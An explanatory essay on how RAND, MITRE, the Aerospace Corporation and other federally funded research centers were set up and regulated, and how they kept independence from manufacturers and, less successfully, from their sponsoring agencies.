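# How RAND and other federally funded research centers kept independence from a single sponsor, and what AI labs could borrow

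## What a federally funded research center is and why the government pays for one

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, does long-term research or advisory work for a United States government agency without belonging to that agency. Its operator, which is a university, a nonprofit corporation or sometimes a company, runs the center and employs its staff. Its sponsor is the agency that supplies most of its work and money. The two sign a sponsoring agreement that sets the center's mission and limits what else it may do. The agreement runs for at most five years before the sponsor must review it and decide whether to renew it. Until 1967 officials called these centers federal contract research centers (FCRCs), and many kept using the old name for years.

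The official register, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), listed 41 centers in February 2026. They spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, all but about half a billion of it federal money, according to the agency's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

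RAND is the best-known operator of FFRDCs, though it is not one itself. Project RAND began in 1946 as an Air Force study contract inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. It became a separate nonprofit corporation in 1948 because it was awkward for an aircraft maker to advise the Air Force, which bought aircraft. RAND runs four centers: Project AIR FORCE, the Arroyo Center for the Army, the National Defense Research Institute for the Pentagon's civilian leadership, and a center for the Department of Homeland Security. MITRE came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory in 1958 to turn SAGE, a computerized air defense network, into a working system. It now runs six centers for sponsors ranging from the Defense Department to the agency in charge of Medicare. The Aerospace Corporation runs one center. A committee of private citizens set up the corporation in 1960, at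 the Air Force's request, to oversee the engineering of missiles and satellites.

### Three types, and who owns them

The Defense Department sorts the centers into three types, and the National Science Foundation uses the same scheme for the whole government. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, gives the current tally:

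- 26 research and development laboratories, which develop and prototype new technology. Lincoln Laboratory and Los Alamos are examples.
- 10 study and analysis centers, which advise on policy, strategy and the choice between alternatives. Project AIR FORCE is one.
- 5 systems engineering and integration centers, which help choose a design, write the technical requirements for a complex system and test whether the result meets them. The Aerospace center and MITRE's defense center belong here.

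The Defense Department's definitions use the words "independent" or "independence" for the study centers and the systems engineering centers but not for the laboratories. This makes sense because a laboratory's main product is technology, which someone can test, while the other two types sell judgment, and a buyer has a hard time telling whether judgment is honest. The study centers, or think tanks, get most of the public attention but a small share of the money. For fiscal year 1995, the Defense Department allotted them $194 million out of $1.25 billion. It allotted the systems engineering centers $722 million, nearly all of it for MITRE and Aerospace.

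Those figures come from *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995). The Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research office, prepared it while members of Congress were arguing over whether the centers still had a purpose.

Official descriptions often get the ownership of these centers wrong. An earlier edition of Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) described them as "owned by the federal government, but operated by contractors." That is true of Los Alamos and most of the other Energy Department laboratories, where the government owns the site, but RAND, MITRE and Aerospace are private nonprofit corporations with their own boards and, for the most part, their own premises. In 1982 the White House science office compared two government lists and found that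 30 of the 35 FFRDCs then in existence were government-owned. The five exceptions were Aerospace, MITRE's defense division, RAND's Project AIR FORCE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the Center for Naval Analyses, the centers whose business was advice or systems engineering. Gallo has since dropped the claim, though the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics still repeated it in 2026. Ownership matters for independence because the Air Force can stop paying RAND but cannot dismiss its president or close its offices.

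### How many there have been

The Office of Technology Assessment identified more than 70 defense centers that had existed at some point since the Second World War, with a peak of 43 in the early 1960s. Its summary dates the peak to 1972, but this must be a mistake, because the appendix counts 43 defense centers in fiscal year 1961, 37 in 1962 and only 13 in 1972, and the main text twice places the peak in the early 1960s. *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000), a history from Sandia National Laboratories (itself an FFRDC), puts the peak lower, at 39, but agrees on the period.

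| Fiscal year | All agencies | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 46 | 27 |
| 1961 | 66 | 43 |
| 1969 | 74 | 16 |
| 1975 | 39 | 9 |
| 1978 | 35 | 6 |
| 1984 | 36 | 10 |
| 1995 | 39 | 10 |
| 2026 | 41 | 10 |

The number of defense centers was already falling fast in the 1960s, while other agencies were still adding centers. Most of the centers that left the list as the defense count fell from 43 to 6 lost the designation but kept operating, some as ordinary nonprofits and others as commercial firms. When the count rebounded in 1984, only one of the four additions, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, was a new institution. The Arroyo Center moved to RAND from another FFRDC, the National Defense Research Institute brought together work RAND was already doing, and the Logistics Management Institute dated from 1961. The government decides which organizations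 are FFRDCs, so the count is a better measure of legal status than of how much outside advice the Pentagon buys.

Some of that advice comes from university affiliated research centers, which are similar institutions. The Defense Department has 15 of them. Each must belong to a university and include education in its mission, and has more freedom to compete for contracts than a federally funded research center does.

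### Why outside government

Pay was the first reason the government didn't hire these researchers as civil servants. In October 1945 the officers planning what became Project RAND concluded that civil service salaries and personnel rules would prevent them from assembling a first-rate scientific group inside government, and that scientists would be reluctant to join a project under direct military administration. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb laboratories, had clear legal authority to run its own laboratories, as Dale and Moy point out. It chose contractors chiefly because most of the scientists did not want to join the military or the civil service.

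The pay argument has an obvious weakness, and Congress noticed it quickly. In the late 1950s, employees of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advised the Secretary of Defense, worked beside civil servants at the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency, doing identical jobs for higher pay. The House Appropriations Committee complained in 1961 that such contracts were to a considerable extent "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales." If pay were the only reason for these contracts, the government could raise federal salaries instead. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually known as the Bell Report after the budget director, David Bell, made raising federal pay a leading recommendation. Kennedy (1962) urged Congress to reform the pay structure that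 same session.

Higher pay would not have changed the chain of command. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that an officer or a civil servant could find it hard to judge equipment that his own boss had ordered. An outside researcher does not report to that boss. The Air Force also wanted physical distance, and it put RAND in California partly so that Washington could not interrupt the staff with daily requests. Physical distance has since become less important as a goal. The federal purchasing rules of 1990 list a "quick response capability" among the things the relationship between sponsor and center should provide.

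Around 1960 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, argued that technical direction of the missile program was the government's job and that the Air Force should build its own staff to do it. The House Committee on Government Operations preferred a private nonprofit. Dale and Moy call this the first congressional validation of the FFRDC's role and think the opposite decision could have forced many of the centers into the civil service or the military.

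### Why outside industry too

A company that builds bombers benefits when the Air Force thinks it needs more of them. That obvious conflict of interest would be reason enough for the Air Force to look elsewhere for advice.

The other reason is that a center can use commercial and military secrets without passing them on to manufacturers. By the 1950s the Air Force lacked the engineers to specify a missile or an air defense network in enough detail to hold a meaningful competition, or to check the winners' work afterwards. Whoever did this work would need to see inside every competing manufacturer, and no firm wants to open its files to a rival. So the Air Force wrote clauses into the manufacturers' contracts that gave Aerospace access to their facilities, people and information, which was tolerable because Aerospace built nothing. A center with access to classified material could also write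 the specification for a system and hand it to industry without revealing the sensitive information behind it.

In return for this access, the centers accepted limits that ordinary contractors do not. They agreed not to make a profit, manufacture products, take commercial clients or compete for federal work. These are the general terms, and individual operators have had some room to do work outside their centers.

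Part of the original argument for the centers has weakened. In the 1940s and 1950s they were almost the only places that practiced operations research, the mathematical study of military operations, or systems analysis. Universities then began to teach these subjects, and consulting firms hired the graduates. By 1995 the centers' defenders were making narrower claims. They said a center could maintain expertise in a field through years when nobody was awarding contracts in it, and could combine the private data of several competing companies. The second claim seems stronger, since a consulting firm that hopes to work for one of those companies next year cannot easily offer to do the same.

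### Two kinds of independence

The terms described so far protect a center's independence from sellers, who would profit from its advice. The agency that pays for the advice can also corrupt it, since the agency may have a favorite weapon or a budget to defend. Independence from the sponsor means freedom to reach and deliver conclusions that the agency does not want. Officials use the word "independent" for both, and it is easy to establish that a center is independent of sellers and assume that it is also independent of its sponsor.

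Avoiding conflicts of interest can make a center more dependent on its sponsor. To show that it has nothing to sell, a center gives up products, commercial customers and competitive federal contracts, which leaves it with mostly the sponsor's money. In fiscal year 1994 the Defense Department supplied $363 million of the Aerospace center's $379 million, and all of the Center for Naval Analyses' $50 million. An aircraft company that loses a study contract because it offended the Air Force can still sell aircraft, perhaps even to the Navy, but Aerospace had no second business. The 1967 criteria, as Gallo sets them out, even required a center to draw at least 70 percent of its funding from the federal government, typically from one agency. A center also relies on its sponsor for special access to secrets, which the sponsor can withdraw.

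The official reply is that a long relationship protects candor, and the purchasing rules list this as one purpose of long agreements. This is partly right, because a center that does not have to bid for its next job has less reason to flatter the customer. But the same customer decides on renewal, so the argument depends on the customer valuing candor more than agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment described the successful centers as committed to the sponsor's objectives but not always to its policies. That distinction is sensible in principle, but it is presumably hard to maintain once a military service has decided that its objective is a particular aircraft.

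The early years of the Institute for Defense Analyses show that nonprofit status does not guarantee independence. The Secretary of Defense's office created the institute in 1956 to support the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon body that judged the military services' competing claims for their weapons. The institute had no hardware to sell, but the director of its evaluation division was also research director of the Pentagon group that the division was supposed to advise. This caused confusion over whether the institute or the government was responsible for the finished work. After a congressional investigation, the two sides abolished the double posts in late 1962 and moved the division out of the Pentagon. Many officers objected that they were losing control of the studies, and a revised decision restored some of it.

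### How the money reaches a center

Some federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) have their own line in the defense budget, but in 1995 those lines made up less than a tenth of the Defense Department's spending on FFRDCs. The rest came from the appropriations for the programs the centers worked on. Congress capped the total, the Pentagon's research directorate divided it among the centers, and the sponsors assigned the tasks. A defense office that was not a center's sponsor had to find the money in its own budget and then persuade the sponsor to assign the work. In fiscal year 2025, the Defense Department accounted for about $7.1 billion of federal research spending at all FFRDCs and the Energy Department for $18.2 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development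 centers*.

The two channels create different pressures. With program money, an office that wants a satellite may also be paying for the technical judgment on it. A separate budget line reduces that pressure because the money arrives whatever one study concludes. Project AIR FORCE got most of its money this way in the 1990s. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a separate line improved the Arroyo Center's chances of objectivity, because the people who decided its funding were not all the same people who received its studies. That separation is modest, and in 1993 the panel that set Project AIR FORCE's priorities and budget consisted of eleven generals and two senior civilians of the Air Force. A single line also makes it easy to punish the whole center by cutting its funding.

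Some centers also charge a fee on top of their costs, which pays for equipment and a small amount of research they choose themselves.

In 1962, Bell and his colleagues wrote that a nonprofit with strong leadership could offer "a degree of independence, both from Government and from the commercial market," a more hopeful view than the arrangement might seem to warrant. Their report was the first broad official review of contracting for research and expertise, but it is weak evidence about the federal research centers because it covered them only in passing. By their account, independence from government depended on who ran the center, whereas a ban on manufacturing works regardless of who runs it.

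## Separating advice from the sale of hardware: how the Aerospace Corporation was founded

In March 1946 the Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a $10 million contract for Project RAND. Personal ties made this easy. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, was close to the company's president, Donald Douglas, and one of Arnold's sons had married Douglas's daughter. A speaker whose talk RAND printed in the mid-1950s called the choice of Douglas "a matter of expediency." An advisory council of aircraft company executives governed the project, and RAND subcontracted some work to Boeing and Northrop, so rival manufacturers had a part in it.

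Douglas's competitors still distrusted its arrangement with RAND. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Douglas was unhappy too, because it believed the government was denying it contracts it might otherwise have won, in order to look even-handed. Dale and Moy add that the Air Force thought Douglas was neglecting RAND and making too much profit from it. By 1948 the Air Force, Douglas and Douglas's competitors all wanted the arrangement to end.

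The RAND Corporation took over the Air Force contract that November, with start-up money from the Ford Foundation. About 300 Douglas employees moved to the new corporation. Franklin Collbohm, who had directed Project RAND at Douglas, ran it until 1967, according to RAND's anniversary volume *Project AIR FORCE* (1996).

### An adviser with nothing to sell

Six years later the Air Force created a similar conflict on a much larger scale. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann reported that the United States could have an intercontinental missile by 1960, but only if an unusually strong group of scientists and engineers took charge of the program. The aircraft company Convair was already working on the missile, called Atlas. Von Neumann's advisers objected to having a manufacturer run the program because they thought neither Convair nor any other aircraft company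 had the scientific depth, not because they doubted the companies' honesty.

The Air Force hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, a new company led by Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, to do systems engineering and technical direction. Systems engineering meant working out what each part of the missile had to do and how the parts would fit together. Technical direction meant supervising the companies that built them. The Air Force held the contracts itself and let Ramo-Wooldridge see both its plans and the manufacturers' confidential data.

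In August 1954, Brigadier General Bernard Schriever, who commanded the missile office in California, stipulated that Ramo-Wooldridge would be ineligible to develop or produce the missile or any of its components. He argued that a new organization without a "production and sales motive" would give the Air Force technical objectivity. His message is in an appendix to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960), in which an outside panel reviewed the arrangement.

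Atlas first flew in June 1957, and by the end of that year both Atlas and Thor, a shorter-range missile, had made successful flights. The outside panel concluded that the arrangement had "worked extremely well," in quality as well as speed. The objections to Ramo-Wooldridge were not about the quality of the engineering it gave the Air Force.

### Why the bar on hardware failed

Aircraft manufacturers complained about the arrangement from the beginning, for two reasons described in *Standardizing the Systems Approach*, a chapter of an Air Force history (Johnson, 2002). They thought one company should hold the main contract for a weapon and manage the other contractors, which was normal practice under Air Force regulations. They also feared that the Air Force was creating a powerful new competitor with inside knowledge of Air Force plans.

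Schriever responded by enforcing the hardware ban. Ramo-Wooldridge separated its advisory staff from the rest of the company and later set up a second headquarters at another site. None of this satisfied the manufacturers, who kept information from Ramo-Wooldridge where they could. The firm needed that information to direct their work, so its rivals' suspicion could spoil its advice even if it had never misused a secret.

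The bar also applied only to the missile programs that Ramo-Wooldridge directed, so the firm was free to manufacture for other customers. Ramo and Wooldridge believed their company could not grow without manufacturing, so they went into computers, semiconductors, aircraft parts and parts for other kinds of missiles. Engineers who had read a rival's missile data still had that knowledge when they worked on something else.

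Then the Air Force began making exceptions. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Ramo-Wooldridge got permission to build missile hardware for testing General Electric's nose cones. Its advisory division became Space Technology Laboratories (STL) in December 1957. STL then built a lunar probe, which was lost in August 1958 when its launcher exploded, and the Pioneer 1 spacecraft, which flew that October. The ban seemed to be disappearing to Ramo-Wooldridge's competitors.

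Ramo-Wooldridge needed a great deal of cash for its new product lines. Thompson Products, a supplier of car and aircraft parts that had financed the company from the start, put in more money in return for stock that would give it over 80 percent of the company by 1966. The hardware ban in Ramo-Wooldridge's contract did not cover Thompson. When the two companies merged at the end of October 1958 into what became TRW, the Air Force's missile adviser became part of a corporation that was free to sell hardware.

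TRW tried to address the problem by making STL a separate subsidiary with its own board, under the wartime air commander Jimmy Doolittle, and keeping TRW's directors and senior managers off that board. Dale and Moy call STL a nonprofit subsidiary, but this must be a mistake, since Johnson reports that TRW made a significant profit from it. Critics objected to the profit and described an adviser putting "its stockholders' interests first and the government's interest second," in the words of Air & Space Forces Magazine. A separate board could keep TRW's managers from giving STL orders, but STL's directors still worked for a company whose shareholders wanted it to grow. According to Astronautics Now, TRW did not much like the compromise either, because it still limited the hardware contracts the company could bid for.

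The outside panel gave a more basic reason why a ban on production was too weak. It wrote that whoever advised the Air Force from a privileged position had to be "basically non-competitive," and in such a fast-moving field companies also competed on experimental systems and new technical approaches. Even under the ban, a company could read its rivals' proposals and then offer the next idea itself.

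### From the hearings to a new corporation

Representative Chet Holifield of California held hearings on STL in February and March 1959. Witnesses attacked STL's "intimate and privileged position" with the Air Force, and Schriever and TRW executives defended it. One proposal was to sell STL to public investors. James H. Douglas, the Secretary of the Air Force, vetoed the plan because he thought any private owner would use STL to make a profit and the trouble would continue. In September the House committee agreed, concluding that to have a future with the Air Force, STL "must be converted into a nonprofit institution."

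Schriever opposed this at first because he expected STL's best engineers to leave. The Air Force had meanwhile appointed the outside panel, led by Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology. Its members included Charles Lindbergh, two men from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and executives of Bendix and Hughes Aircraft. Both companies made military equipment, so some members had the kind of commercial interest the panel was judging.

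Johnson writes that Millikan's panel recommended conversion to a nonprofit. The panel's formal recommendations were less definite. They called for a noncompetitive civilian contractor to do four jobs:

- plan ahead and evaluate new ideas
- sketch the initial design of a system
- judge the manufacturers' proposals
- monitor their progress

The word "nonprofit" appears only in an attachment, which lacked the whole panel's support and also discussed a for-profit company in which TRW would own no share. At least three members thought STL itself might qualify for some of the work if it could be taken out of competition. The panel had therefore set a standard that more than one kind of company might meet, and the House committee and the Air Force chose a nonprofit.

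TRW refused to give up STL, so the Air Force had to start a new company instead of converting STL. The organizers it recruited incorporated Aerospace on June 3, 1960. Within a week Aerospace had a $1 million contract. The next day the Air Force advanced it $5 million, which spared it from asking a foundation for capital as RAND had done.

At that point Aerospace had trustees and a contract but no staff or offices. It employed 15 people at the end of its first month, more than 1,700 after six months and 4,275 by the end of 1962. About 75 percent of the staff came from STL, and Aerospace bought its first buildings from STL too. Its president, Ivan Getting, had been a vice president of Raytheon, another defense manufacturer. As it had with RAND, the Air Force was relying on a new employer to give largely the same people different incentives.

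Schriever insisted that STL continue to direct the ballistic missile programs, the work that had started the dispute. The growing space programs and everything else went to Aerospace, which paid STL under a subcontract until it could take over its share of the work. TRW kept the STL staff who did not move to Aerospace, along with what they had learned since 1954. According to Johnson, the reorganization ended the controversy over TRW's inside position but left industry with the strong new competitor it had feared.

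The Aerospace Corporation's role was narrower than STL's had been. In its first annual report, the corporation said its business was initial engineering and general supervision, and it left detailed engineering to private industry. The Secretary of the Air Force would decide on each exception. The narrower role followed the advice of Millikan's panel, which worried that STL's growth could end in an Air Force "arsenal" that developed and produced weapons itself.

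### Three variations

The origin of Analytic Services, Inc. (ANSER) resembled RAND's at Douglas, but took less than a year. An Air Force planning office hired a small engineering firm to help estimate whether new weapons were feasible. Melpar, which made test equipment for the Defense Department, then bought the firm. In September 1957 Melpar won a contract to run a Scientific Analysis Office with the same people, and it tried to keep them apart from the rest of the company. Other manufacturers and the Air Force's own research command objected.

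The Air Force asked RAND to take the office over. RAND thought this was routine staff work and suggested the Air Force use its own Operations Analysis Office, which had about 200 people. The Air Force declined, apparently because it doubted that another of its own departments would be responsive or objective enough. RAND then helped set up ANSER as a nonprofit in July 1958, with Melpar's analysts as its core.

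The System Development Corporation began as a division of RAND, not of a manufacturer. It trained air defense crews and wrote software for the SAGE network, and it grew to twice the size of the rest of RAND. When RAND separated it in 1957, the original proposal was to make it a for-profit company, but the Air Force refused, citing possible conflicts of interest. This was not yet a settled policy, since the Air Force was relying on a for-profit company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct its missile program that same year.

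MITRE came out of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had designed the SAGE network but in September 1956 declined the job of making all the radars, aircraft and missiles work with it. The Air Force then invited thirteen companies to submit proposals, but only RCA did. According to Johnson, others were put off because the winner could not bid for the contracts to produce the hardware. Air Force headquarters rejected RCA for reasons that are unclear, though Johnson suspects that the trouble with Ramo-Wooldridge had made it wary of another profit-making adviser. The System Development Corporation wanted the job, but Air Force officials thought it unqualified.

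With only MIT left, Secretary Douglas and MIT's acting president, Julius Stratton, met at a colleague's house in Cambridge in January 1958 and agreed to split off the Lincoln division that had been doing most of the integration. The division became MITRE that July, with a charter that limited it to government work, a restriction that RAND and the System Development Corporation did not have. The bidding shows a drawback of separating advice from the sale of hardware. The companies that know most about a technology usually hope to sell it, so strictly barring advisers from selling hardware gives those companies a reason not to advise.

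### What the separation cost

Industry's main complaint about the new nonprofits was that the government had set up and paid for competitors to private companies. On June 2, 1960, the day before Aerospace was founded, critics in the *Congressional Record* described the research centers as nationalized industry that competed with the help of subsidies and paid no taxes. The Office of Technology Assessment conceded that it is "not entirely possible to refute this criticism." Also in 1960, Maurice Stans, Eisenhower's budget director, warned agencies that the government could still be competing with business when a private operator ran a government facility.

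The complaint was stronger for Aerospace than it would have been for Ramo-Wooldridge in 1954. Millikan's panel found that several companies now seemed fully capable of managing the development of such weapons. The Air Force had first gone outside the aircraft industry because the industry lacked the skill, and it made the arrangement permanent just as that reason was fading. The remaining reason was the need for a neutral judge of the companies. The panel accepted this by limiting the adviser to planning, evaluation and monitoring, and by saying that competitive industry should eventually take over the detailed direction of projects.

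Money caused trouble of a different kind. An ordinary company gets its capital from shareholders, who also have a reason to watch what it spends. Aerospace had no shareholders, so the public paid for nearly everything and Congress had to do the watching. Three items were especially awkward:

- **Pay.** The attachment to the panel's report advised any successor to consider STL's salary scales, credit its employees' years toward a pension and think about bonuses for executives. Aerospace could not have hired STL's engineers without competitive terms. But this meant industrial pay at public expense, which the House Appropriations Committee was already attacking in 1961.
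- **Fees.** Critics thought the fees that some centers charged on top of their costs were inconsistent with nonprofit status, although defense purchasing rules explicitly allowed them.
- **Buildings.** Much of STL's tangible value lay in buildings that it owned and that the Air Force's missile office also occupied. The attachment suggested that the Air Force buy or lease them. With Aerospace as the buyer, a private corporation acquired the property with money that came from the Air Force.

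In 1964 Congress capped spending on the defense centers. In May 1965 a House subcommittee spent four days questioning witnesses on Aerospace's finances and management. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Aerospace Corporation* (1965), runs to 231 pages. The subcommittee issued its report, *Aerospace Corporation, study of fiscal and management policy and control* (1965), that August. The General Accounting Office later reviewed the nonprofits that the Pentagon sponsored and recommended a study of whether "institutes" inside the government could do such work instead.

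### The customer that remained

As a nonprofit, Aerospace had no stockholders, but it still depended on the Air Force. The Air Force had supplied the starting capital and assigned the work, and its Secretary ruled on exceptions to the company's role. Some members of Millikan's panel thought that the fee formula in a for-profit company's contract might restrain its growth automatically, whereas only the Air Force could restrain a nonprofit's. They were warning about waste, but the Air Force could also use its control over the company's size to punish it.

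Until fiscal year 1994, the Air Force negotiated a fixed annual fee with Aerospace. From 1995, the size of the fee depended on the company's performance, according to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995). This is a reasonable way to discourage slack work, but it also gives an adviser a reason to please the customer.

How much this matters depends on the question. When Aerospace checks a manufacturer's rocket, the Air Force usually wants the truth, because it will own the rocket. The greater danger in that case is the seller's interest, which the separation dealt with. But moving the engineers out of TRW gave them no new protection if they concluded that the Air Force had chosen the wrong rocket, or should not be building one.

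The Air Force's position as the only large customer also helped keep sellers out. In the mid-1990s SAIC, a commercial defense contractor, tried to buy Aerospace, which would have put the adviser back under a for-profit owner. The Pentagon blocked the purchase in November 1996. A few months later, Washington Technology (1997) reported that a Pentagon advisory panel had drafted a recommendation to contract out much of the centers' work, including expert advice to managers of Air Force space programs. Industry officials thought the draft could help SAIC revive the deal.

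## The rules that bind these centers today

General rules for FFRDCs came more than twenty years after Aerospace's break with TRW, which had settled a dispute over one contractor. In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the part of the White House budget office that sets purchasing policy, issued Policy Letter 84-1 on establishing, using, reviewing and terminating the centers. Officials then added the policy to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. An older edition of the FAR's *Part 35 Research and Development Contracting* cites the letter as its basis. Most of the resulting wording, in section 35.017, dates from February 1990, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sponsoring agreements* (2016).

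### Which text is in force

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole FAR. The FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the regulation, released a replacement for Part 35 that July (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). Agencies could use the new wording at once by issuing a "class deviation," a standing permission to depart from the official text. The Defense Department's deviation, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, stays in effect until the department withdraws it or it is incorporated into the FAR. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted such deviations, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

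As of October 2026, the rules for these centers exist in two versions. The official regulation still has them in section 35.017. The version that most sponsors now follow, the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, moves them to sections 35.401 through 35.409. On September 18, 2026, the council formally proposed a new Part 35, with comments due by October 19. None of the main changes listed in ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) concerns the centers, so their rules will probably become permanent in roughly their current form.

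The rewrite mostly shortened the sentences about these centers, but it tightened one rule and loosened another. The official text, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, only disclaims any government "intent" that a center use its privileged access to compete with private companies. The new text prohibits this with the words "must not." Under the 1990 wording, a sponsor that let other agencies use its center was responsible for making sure their work fit the center's mission. The new text still requires the work to fit but no longer makes the sponsor responsible for ensuring it. Neither change affects a center's independence from its sponsor.

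### Setting up a center

Before founding a new center, an agency must verify that existing sources cannot effectively meet its special research needs. It must also publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, notify the White House science office, and define the mission clearly enough to separate the center's work from work meant for ordinary contractors. The agency head must approve the center. A separate law requires the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA to send Congress a report and wait 60 days before spending defense money to run any center founded since June 1986.

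These steps mainly protect companies that could have done the work, and taxpayers who might pay for something the government could already buy. One requirement instead protects the agency from having to take the center's word for everything. The government must have enough experts of its own to judge the center's work "adequately and objectively."

The requirement to show need is weaker than it looks, because the government limits its own hiring. A sponsor can truthfully report that it has no staff for a task even when the hiring limit is the only obstacle. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) describes a 1991 proposal by an Air Force command to replace 500 contractor employees, some of them at FFRDCs, with civil servants. The command expected to save $17.9 million a year. At one location, 3,300 people applied for 167 jobs. Air Force officials were happy with the people they hired,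 but cuts to the federal workforce stopped the experiment.

The sponsor and the center then sign the sponsoring agreement. At a minimum, it or the agency's own policies must cover:

- the center's purpose and mission
- what happens to assets and debts if the relationship ends
- how the center will use money it has kept from earlier years
- a ban on competing for federal contracts
- whether the center may work for anyone else, and for whom

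The clause on assets can affect a center's independence, because a center that owns its buildings and reserves is more likely to survive a break with its sponsor than one that must hand them over. But the regulation only requires the two sides to settle who owns what, and they could assign everything to the sponsor. The minimum terms do not include a right to publish, to propose questions or to deliver an unwelcome finding. A sponsor may grant these rights, but the agreement is valid without them.

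### Access to secrets, and the limits that come with it

A center gets special access to government and company data, and to government employees and facilities. In exchange, federal regulation requires it to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence" and to be free of organizational conflicts of interest, which exist when a contractor's other business makes its advice unreliable or gives it an unfair advantage. The regulation does not define objectivity or provide a test for it. The conflict rule is easier to enforce because an auditor can look up who else a center works for, but has no such record to check when an author softens a study to please the sponsor.

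The center must also disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. This helps the sponsor find hidden ties to manufacturers. It also lets the sponsor see everything about the center's finances and other customers. The regulation doesn't require the center to make the same disclosures to Congress or the public.

The old limits on manufacturing and bidding remain, except that a center may mass-produce something if a law authorizes it and may bid for a contract to run an FFRDC.

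The bidding ban also has a much larger exemption. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements*, the sponsor need not apply the ban to the center's parent organization, or to the parent's other subsidiaries, in their work outside the center. Without some exemption of this kind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could hardly run Lincoln Laboratory, because the whole university would have to stop competing for federal research contracts. But the exemption depends on a boundary inside one organization, with the same owner on both sides. An industrial firm may even run a center as a "separate operating unit" of a parent company. TRW had that arrangement for Space Technology Laboratories, and a House committee rejected it in 1959. The conflict-of-interest rule would still apply to such a center, but under the regulation the sponsor decides whether the boundary is good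 enough.

In 1996 GAO found that seven of the eight organizations running defense centers, all but the Institute for Defense Analyses, did some work outside them. The share of outside work ranged from about 3 percent at the parent of the Center for Naval Analyses to about 32 percent at RAND. The Pentagon exerted little control over this work until the mid-1990s, when it rejected a MITRE plan for a commercial affiliate and the Air Force resisted a similar idea at Aerospace.

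The center itself needs its sponsor's permission to take outside work, which gives the sponsor a veto over most of the center's other income. Another federal agency can use the center only if private companies do not offer the same work, a rule that protects those companies. Sponsors have tightened and loosened the permission requirement over the years, and a 1976 Pentagon report recommended that the systems engineering centers stick to defense work. A sponsor might refuse permission because it is worried about conflicts of interest or because it wants its adviser to have no other customers, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

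### Renewal every five years

Before renewing an agreement, the sponsor must carry out a comprehensive review. It must consider whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and whether the center is cost-effective and still meets the conditions for setting one up. It must also assess how well the center serves the sponsor's needs, including the center's "ability to maintain its objectivity, independence, quick response capability," technical knowledge and familiarity with the sponsor. The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision on renewal.

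The sponsor therefore grades the center's independence from it in the same assessment as the center's speed and its understanding of what the sponsor wants. An honest official can judge these separately, and it would be odd to leave the main customer out of the review. But the rules let an official criticize a center for not understanding the sponsor's needs. An official who is annoyed by a study can easily make that complaint, even though disagreeing with the sponsor is not a legitimate reason to criticize the center.

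When a sponsor decides to leave, it must tell the other agencies that use the center and give them a chance to take over. If none does, the center closes in an orderly way. This rule is one of the few that could protect a center from its sponsor, but only if another agency already uses the center and can fund it. Under the regulation, sponsors should also keep their support reasonably steady, but only as far as that suits their own needs.

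The Defense Department has added a second approval to renewals. Under its 1994 plan for managing the centers, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had to agree before a sponsor could renew its agreement with a center. This is a real check when the sponsor is a single military service, because the director doesn't work for that service. It is less help to a center whose conclusions have offended the Pentagon's own leadership, because the director answers to that leadership.

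A center's best protection may be its long knowledge of its sponsor's programs, which the regulation mentions only as a convenience. Centers are supposed to know these programs over decades, while officers usually change jobs every few years. In 1991, GAO guidelines advised agencies to keep knowledge of their own programs in-house and to hire advisory contractors only for definite periods. GAO pointed out in 1996 that FFRDCs do the opposite on both counts. It worried that contractors might be taking over decisions that belong to government. But an agency that relies on a center's knowledge will also find it hard to dismiss the center over one bad-tempered argument.

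### The Pentagon's instruction and the ceiling

The Defense Department's own rules are in Instruction 5000.77, which dates from 2018 and replaced a series of management plans. It puts a senior technology official in charge of the program and leaves the day-to-day management of each center to its primary sponsor. The management plans of the 1990s divided responsibility the same way. Under them, sponsors had to check that each task suited their center and send their renewal reports to the research director. From 1996, sponsors also had to justify the fees they paid and screen the parent organizations' work outside the centers.

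The department's idea of a conflict of interest also comes from this period. When it listed the qualities that make a center special, it defined freedom from conflicts as independence from "commercial, shareholder, political, and other associations," without mentioning the sponsor.

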